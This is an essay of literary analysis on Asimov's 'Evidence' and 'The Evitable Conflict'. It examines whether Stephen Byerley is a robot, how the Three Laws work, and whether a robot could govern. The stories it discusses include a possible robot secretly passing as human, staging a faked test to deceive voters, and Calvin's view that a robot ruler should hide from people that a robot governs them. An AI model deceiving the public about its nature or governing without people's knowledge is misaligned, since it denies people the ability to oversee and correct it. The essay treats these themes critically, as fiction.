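# Asimov's Stephen Byerley stories: "Evidence", "The Evitable Conflict" and rule by benevolent machines

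## What are the two stories, and what does a reader need to know about their world?

Stephen Byerley is a politician in two science fiction stories by the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992). In "Evidence" (1946), he runs for mayor while an opponent claims that he is a robot. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), he heads a world government, and four enormous computers direct the world's economy. Both stories belong to a series about robots built so that they cannot harm people. They are the last two of the nine stories from the series collected in *I, Robot*. In the first seven, robots mostly dig, carry, mind children and run equipment in space.

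"Evidence" takes place in an American city at election time. Byerley, a forty-year-old district attorney, is the reform candidate. Francis Quinn, a political boss who never stands for office, has had investigators go through Byerley's life. They found nothing unusual in his past, but nobody has ever seen him eat, drink or sleep. Quinn concludes that Byerley is a robot and threatens to publish the charge unless the U.S. Robot & Mechanical Men Corporation, the only firm that could have made one, helps him prove it. Alfred Lanning, a senior figure at the firm, and Susan Calvin, its expert on the minds of robots, go to see Byerley. He laughs at the charge and refuses to settle it by eating in public. It soon becomes the campaign's only issue. The puzzle is how anyone could prove the charge true or false when the law protects a citizen's body from search and a well-made robot would behave much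 as a very good man does.

"The Evitable Conflict" takes place twenty years later. Byerley, now World Co-ordinator, invites Calvin to his private study to discuss some small economic problems. World Steel has produced twenty thousand long tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are short of their target, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid men off. These problems frighten Byerley because the four computers known as the Machines are supposed to be incapable of error, and he thinks peace depends on people's trust in them. He has toured the world and questioned the official in charge of each quarter of it, and those four interviews make up most of the story. The title reverses "inevitable". Byerley begins with a short history of wars over dynasties, religion and colonies, and argues that people thought each of these conflicts unavoidable and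 that force settled none of them.

### Writing and publication

"Evidence" was the only story Asimov wrote while serving in the United States Army, from November 1945 to July 1946. He started it in January 1946 at Camp Lee, Virginia, and finished it in April in Honolulu, where he was waiting to go on to Operation Crossroads, the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. John W. Campbell, editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, bought it that month and published it in September. "The Evitable Conflict" appeared in the June 1950 issue, also under Campbell's editorship, according to Author Wars' bibliographic listing for the story.

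Orson Welles, the director of *Citizen Kane*, paid $250 for the film rights to "Evidence" but never used the story. Asimov had expected the film to make him famous. His wife, Gertrude, thought he should hold out for more money, but neither of them thought of asking for an option, under which Welles would have had to pay again every few years or give the rights back. In 1977–78 Harlan Ellison wrote a screenplay of *I, Robot*, with a structure modelled on *Citizen Kane*, in which a reporter looks into Calvin's rumoured love affair with Byerley. No studio filmed it, but it appeared in a magazine in 1987 and as a book in 1994.

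Gnome Press published *I, Robot* on 2 December 1950, in a first printing of 5,000 copies. Asimov had wanted to call it *Mind and Iron*, a phrase Calvin uses in the opening pages, and he objected when the publisher took the title of a 1939 story by Eando Binder (the pen name of brothers Earl and Otto Binder). Both Byerley stories also appear in *The Complete Robot* (1982) and *Robot Visions* (1990).

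### The linking passages and Susan Calvin

For the 1950 book, Asimov tied the nine stories together with an interview. A reporter from the Interplanetary Press talks to Calvin as she retires from U.S. Robots at seventy-five. Her recollections fill the gaps between stories and provide nearly all the dates and much of the political history.

Calvin is a robopsychologist, a specialist who explains and predicts what robots do by reasoning from the rules in their brains. She took her first degree at Columbia in 2003 and her doctorate in 2008. The reporter says she joined the company in 2008, but she says 2007. In the interview she describes robots as "a cleaner, better breed than we are", and in "Evidence" she tells Byerley that she likes them considerably better than human beings. She gives the last and most striking explanation of events in both stories, so a reader has reason to keep her bias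 in mind.

The interview is a loose framing device. "Evidence" includes scenes that Calvin did not witness, such as Byerley's evening at home after her visit and a private call between him and Quinn. For one earlier story, "Runaround", the reporter mentions that he got the details from an engineer who was there. Asimov gives no such explanation for "Evidence", which he wrote for the magazine four years before he created the reporter.

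The interview also accounts for the biggest difference between the two printed versions of "Evidence". The 1946 version in *Astounding* ends when the door closes behind Calvin after her last conversation with Byerley. The book continues with the reporter, who stares at her in horror and asks whether it is all true, and she tells him what she believes Byerley was. *The Complete Robot* leaves the interview out, so its ending is closer to the 1946 one.

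The other changes in the second half of the story are small. Byerley claims his rights against a search under the "World Articles" in the magazine and the "Regional Articles" in the book. Asimov probably altered the name to suit his new chronology, in which a world federation does not arrive until twelve years after the campaign. He cut some lines in which Byerley, as a specialist in the Articles, guarantees that Quinn will never show grounds for searching a certain country house. He also changed a faint smile from Calvin to a nod. Calvin tells Byerley as she leaves that she hopes to vote for him as Co-ordinator in five years' time, which looks like a later addition but was already in the 1946 magazine version.

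### Robots and the Three Laws

The robots in these stories think by means of a positronic brain, a spongy globe of platinum-iridium about as big as a human brain. Asimov took the name from the positron, the antimatter counterpart of the electron, and did not trouble with the physics. What counts for the plots is that designers can work out a brain's pathways on paper and predict how it will respond, and that nobody can build one without the Three Laws of Robotics. Powell, one of the engineers in "Runaround" (1942), recites them:

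1. A robot "may not injure a human being" or, by doing nothing, let one "come to harm."
2. It has to follow "the orders given it by human beings", unless an order would make it break the First Law.
3. It has to keep itself from being destroyed, but only "as long as such protection does not conflict with the First or Second Laws."

The wording of the Laws barely changed afterwards. *Feminine Intuition* (Asimov, 1969), the first Calvin story in twelve years, prints them as a numbered list above the text. That list differs from Powell's version by a comma and a singular "Law". Characters in "Evidence" mostly call the Laws "Rules".

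"Runaround" also shows how the order of priority works in practice. Powell and his partner Donovan are on Mercury, and they need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away, but Speedy doesn't come back. Gas near the pool would corrode his metal, and his makers have strengthened the Third Law in him because he cost as much as a battleship. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls on him only weakly. At a certain distance from the pool the two pulls are equal, and Speedy circles there, babbling Gilbert and Sullivan as if drunk. Changing the danger would only change the distance at which he circles. Powell finally walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alive by himself. An older robot comes to save him although he shouts at it to stay away, because the First Law outranks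 an order. Then Speedy recovers too and carries him into the shade.

The Laws in Asimov's robots act as forces of varying strength. The higher-ranked Law usually wins, but a strong Third Law can hold a weak Second Law to a draw. The First Law overrides the other two in this episode. A character in the book's opening story, "Robbie", says owners need not worry about that Law because a robot would stop working long before enough could go wrong to alter it. This makes Quinn's accusation peculiar, because in Byerley's world, proof that someone has broken one of the Laws is proof that they are human.

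### Law and politics in Byerley's time

The U.S. Robot & Mechanical Men Corporation (U.S. Robots) is the only maker of positronic robots in the Solar System. It once sold them, and in 1996 a family paid half a year's income for Robbie, a nursemaid robot that cannot speak. Trade unions opposed robots because they competed for jobs, some religious groups opposed them altogether, and hostility grew when robots began to talk. Between 2003 and 2007 most governments banned robots on Earth except for scientific research. The firm nearly failed before it found customers off the planet, such as the mines on Mercury.

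By the time of Byerley's campaign, strict rules ban robots from every inhabited world. U.S. Robots only leases its robots, so it still owns each one and is responsible for whatever it does. The government closely supervises the manufacture of the brains, and the firm re-uses or destroys those of worn-out robots. Quinn's threat has force because, if Byerley is a robot, he is on Earth illegally and the firm is responsible for him. Quinn even suggests a motive for the firm, since a public used to a capable robot mayor might be willing to accept robot butlers.

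The Fundamentalists are the most vocal opponents of robots in "Evidence". They have no party and no formal religion. Asimov describes them as people who never adapted to the Atomic Age and who long for a simple life that probably did not seem simple to those who lived it. In "The Evitable Conflict", set twenty years later, an offshoot called the Society for Humanity campaigns against the Machines. It has few members, but they include directors of large companies.

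The Machines are an odd exception to the ban. Byerley says they are robots as far as the First Law is concerned, and by 2052 they direct all industry on Earth, the most heavily inhabited world. Asimov never explains how the rules came to allow this. Perhaps the public objected less to a stationary computer than to a humanoid robot that might take someone's job, which was the Fundamentalists' complaint.

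Nations have also disappeared. The United States was still a country when Calvin was a child, but after the last World War nations began to group themselves into Regions, and by 2052 there are four: Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern. A Co-ordinator heads each Region. Once the Regions federate, the head of the world government takes that title and the Regional heads become Vice-Co-ordinators. Calvin calls the period a Golden Age compared with the century before, and she credits robots with it.

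| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Lawrence Robertson founds U.S. Robots; birth of Susan Calvin |
| 2002 | First mobile robot that can speak |
| 2003–2007 | Most governments ban robots on Earth, except for research |
| 2032 | Byerley's campaign for mayor ("Evidence") |
| about 2037 | Byerley becomes a Regional Co-ordinator |
| 2044 | The Regions form a federation, with Byerley as first World Co-ordinator |
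| 2052 | Byerley consults Calvin about the Machines ("The Evitable Conflict") |
| 2056 | Death of Byerley |
| 2057 | Calvin retires and talks to the reporter |
| about 2064 | Death of Calvin, at eighty-two |

The dates of Byerley's career come from what Calvin says in the interview, and some have to be worked out by subtraction. For instance, she says that he died "last year" and that the affair of the Machines was five years before the interview. In the two stories themselves, Asimov does not say what year the action takes place.

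## Is Stephen Byerley a robot?

Quinn first tells Lanning that Byerley never eats. When Lanning doubts it, Quinn says instead that nobody has ever seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep. Byerley seizes on the difference when Lanning and Calvin come to his office, since a man nobody has seen eat may still have dinner at home every night.

Byerley admits that he sleeps little and dislikes eating with other people, a habit he calls probably neurotic. He asks Lanning to imagine that Quinn had reported only observations: a man hardly ever eats in company, has not fallen asleep in the middle of a case, once sat up at night with a book, and had no food in his refrigerator. He says Lanning would have sent for a straitjacket. The word "never" makes the same observations sound like proof. The wiki TV Tropes lists the scene as an example of absence of evidence. Byerley overstates his point a little, since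 months of close watching without seeing a single meal would be odd for most people and should raise some suspicion. How much depends on how closely the investigators watched him, which Asimov doesn't say.

### The apple

Lanning wants Byerley to eat a meal in a restaurant, in front of witnesses and a camera. Byerley refuses. He then guesses that Calvin has brought food in her purse, and she hands him an apple. He bites into it and swallows, which briefly relieves Lanning, but Calvin says that eating it proves nothing.

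Her reason is that people have looked at other people all their lives and would notice an imitation that was only nearly right. Byerley's skin, irises and hand bones have no such flaws. Anyone who took that much trouble over a robot would also have given it a way to eat, if only for emergencies like this one. Lanning later confirms that such a body is possible. His firm has experimentally grown human flesh and skin from human ova over a porous silicone plastic skeleton, though without a positronic brain inside, and he says the result would defy external examination.

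Calvin's argument rules out every outward sign as proof that Byerley is human. A robot that had passed for a well-known lawyer for three years would have to be an excellent imitation, and an excellent imitation would pass the next inspection too. Eating the apple shows only that Byerley is not a crude robot, and a crude robot would not have been elected district attorney.

Lanning wants Byerley to eat in public because it would get his company out of trouble, and he doesn't much care whether the test is sound. Byerley has just shown that he can eat, but he still refuses, for political reasons. He is as anxious to win the election as Quinn is to stop him, and the accusation will bring him publicity, so he means to let Quinn commit himself to it. Whether he is a robot or a man, Byerley has a motive for keeping the question open, so his evasions tell us less than they would if he only wanted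 to clear his name.

### Calvin's one-way test

Calvin tells Quinn that there are only two ways to prove that Byerley is a robot. One is to dissect or X-ray him, and the other is to study his behaviour. Nobody can build a positronic brain without the Three Laws, so if Byerley breaks one of them, he is not a robot, but she says that keeping them all would prove nothing.

Every robot keeps the Laws, so anyone who breaks them is not a robot, but someone who keeps them may still be human. Similarly, every surgeon has a medical degree, but someone with a medical degree may be a psychiatrist. To show that some human beings keep the Laws, Calvin matches each one to something people expect of a good person. The Third Law corresponds to the instinct of self-preservation. The Second corresponds to deferring to proper authority, such as a doctor, an employer or a government, and following laws and customs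 even when they are inconvenient. The First corresponds to loving others as oneself and risking one's life to save another. If Byerley does all this, he "may be a robot, and may simply be a very good man."

Quinn complains that Susan Calvin, the expert he has hired, is telling him he can never prove Byerley a robot. She answers that she may be able to prove that Byerley is *not* a robot. Her test can only clear Byerley, so it is no use to Quinn, who wants to ruin him.

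Breaking the Laws would show that Byerley is human, but obeying them would not show that he is a robot, because the Laws concern what someone does and not why. Googe's *I Ought to be Thy Adam* (2017), a master's thesis in religious studies, describes the Laws as a practical ethics of behaviour that Asimov intended for humans as well as robots. The review site Asimov Reviews similarly says of this story that people would do well to follow the Laws but can break them, while robots cannot. An observer who sees only good conduct cannot tell whether the person could have acted otherwise.

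Lanning thinks Byerley cannot be a robot because he is a prosecutor, and prosecutors send people to their deaths. The Laws make no allowance for guilt, he says, and a robot may not harm a human being of "variety skunk, or variety angel." Quinn, who needs Byerley to be a robot, points out that Byerley boasts of never having prosecuted an innocent man and has left scores of people untried because the evidence did not satisfy him.

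Calvin has a better explanation of how a robot could prosecute people who may be executed. She asks Lanning to imagine a robot that finds a madman about to set fire to a house full of people. It would try to stop him without killing him. If killing him were the only way, it would kill him, and afterwards it would need psychotherapy because the conflict might drive it mad. She says Byerley has done nothing so drastic. He establishes facts about dangerous people, and then a jury convicts, a judge passes sentence and an executioner kills. She has also checked his career and found that he has never asked for the death sentence in a closing speech, has spoken in favour of abolishing it, and has given generously to research into the neurology of crime.

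The division of labour is a weak excuse, because a prosecutor knows what may happen to the people he convicts, and the First Law forbids letting people come to harm through inaction. Calvin relies more on the argument that Byerley protects the greater number. The critic Donald Palumbo sees the essence of the Zeroth Law in this exchange. That was Asimov's later name for the rule that puts humanity above any single person.

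The case of the madman is also a problem for Calvin's own test. A robot that killed him to prevent a larger harm would have harmed a human being and would still be a robot. So one harmful act cannot prove that Byerley is human unless we also know that there was no larger harm to prevent. Calvin could reply that a robot would show signs of breakdown after hurting someone, so Byerley would be human if he stayed calm. This test is weaker than the one she gave Quinn, because it requires someone to examine Byerley's state of mind as well as his actions.

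Nobody in the story tests whether Byerley obeys the Second Law, although it would be the easiest Law to test. He disregards what people tell him to do throughout the campaign. He won't eat Lanning's public meal, and he goes out to face a hostile crowd after his campaign manager, Lenton, tells him he can't. If these count as orders, then by Calvin's rule Byerley is human. Someone who thinks he is a robot could answer that the First Law outranks an order, and that Byerley may believe people will be better off with him as mayor. Or his builder may have given him a firm instruction that outweighs casual ones, as a strengthened Third Law did for the robot in "Runaround". Either answer would explain his disobedience, but it would also make it harder to say what counts as breaking a Law.

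### The warrant and the X-ray shield

The accusation reaches the public a week before Byerley's party is due to nominate him. People laugh at first and then begin to wonder. The party has no substitute, so it nominates him anyway, without enthusiasm. The next day a newspaper prints the gist of an interview with Calvin, which gives the Fundamentalists a new reason to be angry. U.S. Robots fills its plants with armed guards, and police surround Byerley's house.

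An official named Harroway arrives with a court order to search the premises for illegal robots. Byerley tells him to go ahead, and Harroway and two policemen return after ten minutes. Harroway then admits, with some embarrassment, that he has been told to search Byerley himself with an X-ray device called a Penet-radiation unit.

Byerley asks to see the order again and reads out what it covers: "the dwelling place belonging to Stephen Allen Byerley", with its garage, outbuildings and grounds. He points out that it doesn't cover the inside of his body. Harroway replies that he may search anything he finds in the house, and Byerley is in the house. Byerley answers that he isn't furniture but an adult citizen, with a psychiatric certificate to prove it, and has a Right of Privacy under the Regional Articles. Harroway then makes his best point, that a robot has no such right. Byerley agrees,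 but says the order still won't do, because it refers to a house belonging to him. Since a robot can't own property, he argues, the court has implicitly recognised him as human.

Byerley also warns that he will sue for an injunction and damages if Harroway's employer gets a new order that avoids the admission. Quinn's side would then have to prove that he is a robot using information it already has, or pay heavily for trying to take away his rights.

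Quinn therefore needs an X-ray to prove that Byerley is a robot, but he cannot X-ray him without consent until he has that proof. A judge might reasonably object that "belonging to" was a clerk's way of identifying a house, not a finding about its owner. The threatened lawsuit is the stronger part of Byerley's argument because it rests on the burden of proof. Either way, the episode shows that Byerley is a good lawyer, as Quinn had already told Lanning, but it is not evidence about whether he is a robot.

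Harroway leaves with his hand in his pocket, where he has a tiny camera that takes pictures by reflected X-rays. The picture comes out overexposed. Quinn then calls Byerley on the visorphone, a telephone with a screen, and threatens to make it public that Byerley wears a shield against X-rays. He says this will show everyone that Byerley doesn't dare face one. Byerley answers that Quinn's men tried to invade his privacy illegally. He says he refuses an X-ray to maintain his rights on principle, as he will maintain other people's if elected. Quinn thinks this is too high-sounding for anyone to believe.

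The shield is more suspicious than the uneaten meals, because Byerley must have put it on deliberately. It could hide a robot's metal or plastic, but a man could also wear it because he expected, correctly, that someone would photograph him illegally. Byerley also wants the story to run until election day, so he has good reason to block the one test that would end it quickly.

### Quinn's theory about John

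On the same call, Quinn says he thinks Byerley was built by a disabled man from his household, who was missing according to the report of the search. Byerley says the man is his old teacher, who has been resting in the country for two months. The teacher was a lawyer before he became disabled, and he now has a government licence as a research biophysicist and his own laboratory. Quinn tells Byerley that the teacher is the real Stephen Byerley, who was in the car accident, and that the candidate is a robot the teacher made.

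Calvin later tells Byerley the whole theory, and tells it better than Quinn. In her account, Stephen Byerley was a young lawyer, an idealist and a powerful speaker, with a flair for biophysics. An accident killed his wife and took his legs, his face and his voice. He refused plastic surgery and withdrew from the world. Somehow he got hold of a positronic brain with the greatest capacity for ethical judgement yet developed, and grew a body around it. He trained it to be everything he could no longer be and sent it out under his name, while he stayed at home as an old teacher whom nobody saw.

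Asimov gives readers a good deal of support for this that Quinn never has. The evening after Lanning's visit, Byerley comes home to John, who sits in a wheelchair. Half of John's face is scar tissue, and his voice is a hoarse whisper. Byerley carries him out to the garden and tells him about the accusation. John says it's impossible and asks how Byerley knows, and when he understands that it's true, he tears at the grass. Byerley calls him the brilliant one in the family, says he has an idea, and asks John to "tell me if we can do it". The scene ends before he explains. It would be odd for Byerley to need John's help with a purely political plan.

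When the teacher, John, returns to the city a week before the election, the narrator puts "teacher" in quotation marks. Byerley asks whether John's part went well, and John says that it went well enough and that there will be no trouble there. Neither Quinn nor Calvin ever hears this conversation.

The theory also has weak points. Lanning insists that the controls on positronic brains would stop anyone from making one in secret. Quinn can only suggest that the firm might have accidentally failed to destroy one, and Calvin says only that the brain was obtained "somehow." The dates are slightly inconsistent too. When Quinn first describes Byerley's past to Lanning, he puts the accident before law school. In Calvin's version, the injured man was already a lawyer, and Byerley says the same of John. Perhaps the robot went to law school in his place, or perhaps Asimov put the events in the wrong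 order by mistake.

Quinn never gets to test the theory. He threatens to search the place in the country, but Byerley points out that a sick man's right of privacy is even stronger than his own. Quinn would have to show just cause before a court let him in. He ends the call believing that he has still won, because the voters are now sure that Byerley is a robot. He says Byerley could easily have disproved the charge by breaking one of the Laws.

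### The punch and the loophole

A week before the election, Byerley insists on speaking from a balcony to a crowd of fifty thousand that the Fundamentalists have organised. Much of the world watches on screens. Lenton expects the crowd to stone him. Nobody can hear the speech over the shouting. Then a thin man pushes to the front. Byerley angrily waves away the policeman who goes after him, offers to answer any legitimate question and tells a guard to bring the man up.

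Instead of asking a question, the man sticks out his chin and tells Byerley to hit him, because a robot can't hit a human being. Byerley says he has no reason to. The man calls him a monster and a make-believe man, and Byerley knocks him down. He apologizes and asks his people to take the man inside and make him comfortable. Calvin, who is watching from her car, calls to a reporter that Byerley is human as she drives off. Byerley goes on to win the election.

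By Susan Calvin's own test, the punch is decisive evidence that Byerley is human. A robot can't hurt a human being, and Byerley has just hit a man in front of millions. A robot that had harmed one man for the good of many would be shaken afterwards, and Byerley doesn't appear to be.

Calvin visits Byerley once more, after midnight, a week before he takes office. He explains that he planned the punch. His own people had spread the story that he had never hit anyone, that he couldn't, and that failing to hit someone who provoked him would prove he was a robot. Then he gave a silly, heavily publicized speech, and "almost inevitably, some fool fell for it." He calls it a shyster trick, which worked because of the atmosphere he had created.

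Byerley admits to Calvin that he provoked the heckler's challenge on purpose. If he is human, that explains the whole scene, since he needed only a crowd and one angry man. Calvin says she is sorry he is human, because she likes robots and thinks one would make the best possible civil executive. But she adds that Quinn didn't think of everything. The disabled man who lived with Byerley spent three months in the country before the election and came back just in time for the speech. If he had already built a robot to be Byerley, he could have built a second to play the heckler, which would have been much simpler. As she leaves, Calvin says a robot may strike a human being without breaking the First Law in one case, when the human being is "merely another robot."

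The timing fits, since Lanning had told Quinn that someone with all the equipment, including the brain, could make a humanoid robot in two months. The second robot would only have needed to push through a crowd, say a few lines and fall over. The heckler's clothes are too short for his limbs, as they might be on a body that had never worn any before. Byerley brings him up on stage himself, and afterwards has his own people take him inside, where no stranger can examine him. But all of this would fit equally well if the heckler were a badly dressed fanatic and Byerley a politician with good manners.

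The trick also doubles the hardest part of Quinn's theory, because Byerley's builder would now have to have obtained two positronic brains.

It isn't clear when Calvin worked out the trick. According to Asimov Reviews, she did so in retrospect, in which case she was sincere with the reporter. But if she already suspected it when she called out from the car, she was willing to lie for Byerley, or at least to let a false verdict stand, even though she had told Lanning she would sooner resign than lie for the company.

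### Putting figures on the evidence

A worked example shows why the punch seems so conclusive and why it isn't. It uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing a probability when new evidence comes in. Take the odds that Byerley is a robot, and multiply them by how much likelier the evidence is from a robot than from a human being:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence from a robot ÷ chance of the evidence from a human)

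The figures here are invented. Suppose that, before anyone looks at his conduct, a man in Byerley's position has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a robot. A robot is certain to have a record as clean as his, and suppose that 1 human in 100 has one. The clean record then multiplies the odds that he is a robot by 100, from 1:999 to 100:999, which is a chance of about 9%.

If a robot could never throw the punch, the second factor would be zero, and so would the chance that Byerley is a robot, whatever it had been before. The crowd reasons this way. Calvin's loophole makes the factor small but not zero. Suppose that 60% of human candidates would have thrown the punch, and that 20% of robot candidates would have managed to set up another robot as the target. A human candidate is then three times as likely as a robot candidate to throw the punch, and the odds that Byerley is a robot fall to 100 to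 2,997, a probability of about 3%.

The calculation is easier to follow as a count of 100,000 imaginary candidates. The last line of the count adds John's absence. A robot that staged the punch would need its builder away making the second robot, so all the remaining robots have an absent friend. Suppose that 1 in 10 of the humans also has an absent friend, for innocent reasons.

| Candidates who remain | Robots | Humans | Chance of a robot |
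|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Record as clean as Byerley's | 100 | 999 | about 9% |
| Also throws the punch | 20 | about 599 | about 3% |
| Also has a disabled friend who was away for those months | 20 | about 60 | 25% |

On these figures, Byerley is still probably human, but the chance that he is a robot is 250 times greater than it was at the start. The figures leave out the uneaten meals and the X-ray shield, which would raise that chance further. The starting figure matters most. If only 1 candidate in 100,000 were a robot, the same evidence would leave the chance at about 0.3%, and if 1 in 10 were, it would be about 97%. Lanning's account of how closely the government guards the brains is a reason to start very low. Readers have heard Byerley and John talking in private, so they have reason to settle on a much higher chance than Quinn or the voters would.

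### Calvin's opinion and the atomised body

In the ending that Asimov added for *I, Robot*, the reporter asks Calvin whether the story is true, and she says, "All of it". He concludes that the great Byerley was simply a robot. She replies that nobody will ever find out, but adds, "I think he was." She says that when Byerley decided to die, he had his body atomised so that there would never be any legal proof, and asks what difference it would make.

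Susan Calvin, the world's leading expert on robots, knew Byerley for more than twenty years and thinks he was a robot. But she has a reason to want him to be one, because she likes robots better than people, thinks a robot would make an ideal ruler, and considers Byerley to have been a very good mayor and Co-ordinator. Before she starts the story, she also tells the reporter that she is thinking "of a man". The narrator of "The Evitable Conflict" uses the same word, calling Byerley the one man Calvin could like and trust. Given her low opinion of people, that trust might itself hint that he was a robot.

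Byerley's decision to have his body atomised is better evidence than Calvin's opinion. A robot would have had an obvious reason to do it, because any doctor who opened the body would have found out. A human Byerley had less to gain, since an autopsy would have cleared his name for good. But he had refused on principle to let anyone look inside him while he was alive, and may have felt the same about his corpse. Only Calvin says he did it to prevent legal proof.

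Calvin also says that Byerley arranged to die because he knew people no longer needed him. This matches what she told him on her last visit in "Evidence", that a robot ruler would leave after a decent term and never let people know a robot had ruled them, because knowing would hurt them. Either Byerley did what she had predicted, or her prediction has shaped how she remembers his death.

### Robot, outsider or victim of a smear

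Asimov's closest thing to a later comment on the question is in *Forward the Foundation*, one of his last novels, set many thousands of years after the Byerley stories. Palumbo reports that it compares the robot Daneel, who is living under a human name, with two legendary robots who had allegedly passed as human. They are Byerley and Andrew Martin, who slowly turns himself into a human being in "The Bicentennial Man". Readers could take this as an answer, but it is a legend inside a novel, and one would expect such a legend about Byerley to survive whether or not the charge was true.

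Many reference works treat Byerley as a robot. Palumbo calls him "the humaniform robot", and Penguin Random House's blurb for Asimov's *Robot Visions* calls him "the humanoid robot". EBSCO's entry on *I, Robot* says the stories end with a generation of humanoid robots that nobody can distinguish from people, although the book raises this possibility only about Byerley and perhaps a heckler. LitCharts' *Stephen Byerley Character Analysis* is closer to the text, saying that Calvin agrees he is a robot but can never prove it. By contrast, the study guide in *Novels for Students* concludes that readers never learn the truth, and Shmoop's *Stephen Byerley* describes him as either a robot or a very good human, with no way to know which.

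The undecided reading best fits what the characters can know. But I would give the garden scene more weight than these guides do, because it is hard to explain if John is only a retired teacher. A human Byerley might have asked a brilliant friend for campaign advice, but he would have had less reason to ask, when the friend came back almost three months later, whether the friend's "part" had gone well. The 1946 story suggests that Byerley is a robot, even without Calvin's opinion.

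Palumbo's comparison also suggests reading Byerley as someone who is passing, meaning that he lives as a member of a group that would expel him if it knew his origins. The story supports this: the law bars robots from inhabited worlds, a robot can own nothing and has no privacy, and the heckler calls Byerley a make-believe man. When the reporter reacts with horror in the book, Calvin tells him that he shares an unreasoning prejudice. But the reading depends on Byerley being a robot, and a passing story usually shows how keeping the secret hurts the person. Asimov shows Byerley's thoughts so rarely that we can't tell whether it hurts him.

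The story can be read politically whether or not Byerley is a robot. Shmoop's *I, Robot "Evidence" Summary* compares the accusation to the demand "where's the birth certificate?", presumably a reference to the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Quinn keeps his own name out of the campaign and accuses Byerley of something he can hardly disprove, and soon nobody discusses anything else. The story also appeared in *Election Day 2084* (1984), an anthology of science fiction about the future of politics.

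But Byerley is not the innocent victim this comparison suggests. He could have ended the affair at the start by eating in a restaurant, and he cheerfully tells Quinn that it has turned him from an obscure lawyer into a world figure. His own people then convince the public that a punch will settle the question, and he throws one. Even if he is human, he has beaten a false charge with a stunt. If he is a robot, Quinn's smear was true, and the voters elected him because of a faked test.

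## Could a robot bound by the Three Laws do a politician's job?

On her last visit in "Evidence", Calvin tells Byerley that a robot would make the best possible civil executive. Because of the Three Laws, it could not harm people and would be "incapable of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice." After a decent term it would leave office, even though it could live for ever.

The Three Laws would prevent some political failings but not others. A robot that can't harm people can't jail its critics or cut off the water to a district that voted against it, so the First Law rules out most of what people mean by tyranny. A robot would also be hard to bribe, because the only thing the Laws make it want for itself is survival, which ranks below protecting and obeying humans. Prejudice is harder to exclude, because a robot could believe something false about a group of people and harm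 them without knowing it. The Laws don't prevent stupidity either, so a robot mayor trying to obey all three could still miscalculate the height of a flood wall and cause people to drown.

Calvin's argument is a grander version of one in "Robbie". George Weston tells his wife that their daughter's robot nursemaid "just can't help being faithful and loving and kind", which is more than anyone can say for a human one. A mayor has a harder job than a nursemaid, though, because he looks after many people who want different things.

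### A simpler brain and its advisers

Byerley objects that a robot might fail because no positronic brain has ever equalled the complexity of a human one. Calvin answers that the robot would have advisers, and that even a human can't govern without help.

She is right that no mayor designs his own flood walls. But advisers disagree, and then the mayor has to choose between them. If he chooses badly, the simpler brain is still a problem. If he always does what they tell him, the advisers are governing, and they can be as corrupt and prejudiced as any human politician.

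Two details in the story support Calvin's argument. The robot in Quinn's theory has a brain made for ethical judgement, which Calvin calls the highest function robots have reached. Such a brain might be poor at engineering but good at settling competing claims, which is closer to what a mayor needs. And if Byerley is a robot, he already governs himself as she recommends, since he takes his trouble with Quinn home to John before acting on it.

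Oddly, Byerley himself raises the objection. If he is a robot, he may be describing his own limits or trying to find out how much Calvin has guessed. Nobody could make the same objection to the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", whose calculations are too complicated for any human to check.

### The madman and the greater number

A ruler often has to choose between people, and Calvin's answer to Lanning about prosecutors shows how she thinks a robot would do so. She says Byerley "protects the greater number and thus adheres to Rule One at maximum potential." In her example, a robot that kills a madman to save a household breaks Rule One "to adhere to Rule One in a higher sense."

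The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Usually a robot can obey both parts, but with the madman it can't, since killing him injures a human being and sparing him lets the household burn. The Law doesn't rank these two duties or mention numbers. The higher sense is Calvin's own addition, a rule to do whatever leaves fewer people harmed.

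Lanning reads the Law as a prohibition that holds whatever the consequences, while Calvin reads it as a consequentialist would, judging an act by its total results. These are different ethics, and they conflict in exactly the cases that governments face, though Googe's thesis treats the Laws as a single practical ethics.

Most people would agree with Calvin about the madman, but partly because he is guilty. A police officer who shoots an arsonist can say that the arsonist brought it on himself. Calvin can't use that reason, because she doesn't dispute Lanning's point that the Laws ignore guilt. She relies instead on the number of people in the house.

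Counting lives can justify acts that most people would refuse to commit. In a standard example from moral philosophy, a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants and one healthy visitor whose organs would save them all. Hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may kill the visitor. A robot surgeon that counted lives and ignored who was guilty would have trouble seeing how the visitor differs from the madman. Calvin could reply that the robot would look for every other solution first, and that fear of hospitals would cause more suffering. Those are good reasons to expect such killings to be very rare, but they don't rule them out.

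Now suppose the house has only one person in it. With one life on each side, counting doesn't help, and the robot might do nothing, like Speedy circling the selenium pool. A human police officer would save the person in the house without much hesitation.

Calvin fears that the robot would break down afterwards. That would be a sign of a good conscience, but emergency services, armies and governments need leaders who can make a terrible choice and still be fit to make another the next day.

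### Punishment, taxes and war

As a prosecutor, Byerley can say that other people pass sentence and carry it out. This excuse weakens as he rises, because a head of government is responsible for the people who carry out the orders. In many countries with a death penalty, a president or governor can stop an execution. A robot with that power would presumably use it every time, unless it thought sparing the prisoner would lead to more deaths.

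Prison harms prisoners too. A robot could justify imprisoning someone to protect other people, but not because the prisoner deserved it. Calvin says Byerley apparently believes in curing criminals instead of punishing them, and she finds this significant. Many human reformers have thought the same. But voters disagree about whether criminals deserve to suffer, and a robot candidate would have its answer built in.

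Taxes show the difficulty better than executions do, because an ordinary tax bill doesn't kill anyone. Suppose a city of 100,000 people could charge everyone another $20 a year and spend the $2 million on ambulances that would save two lives a year. If losing money is a harm, the First Law forbids a robot mayor to collect the tax. But if the mayor doesn't collect it, two people a year die through its inaction, which the First Law also forbids.

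Calvin's rule about the greater number gives the wrong answer here, because the tax harms 100,000 people and its absence harms two. To get the right answer, the mayor has to know how much worse it is to die than to lose $20. Almost everyone would agree in this case, but they might not if the ambulances cost each taxpayer $2,000, or if the money went to a library. The Laws contain no scale for comparing such things. The brain's designers would have to supply one or the robot would have to work it out, and much of politics consists of arguing about that scale.

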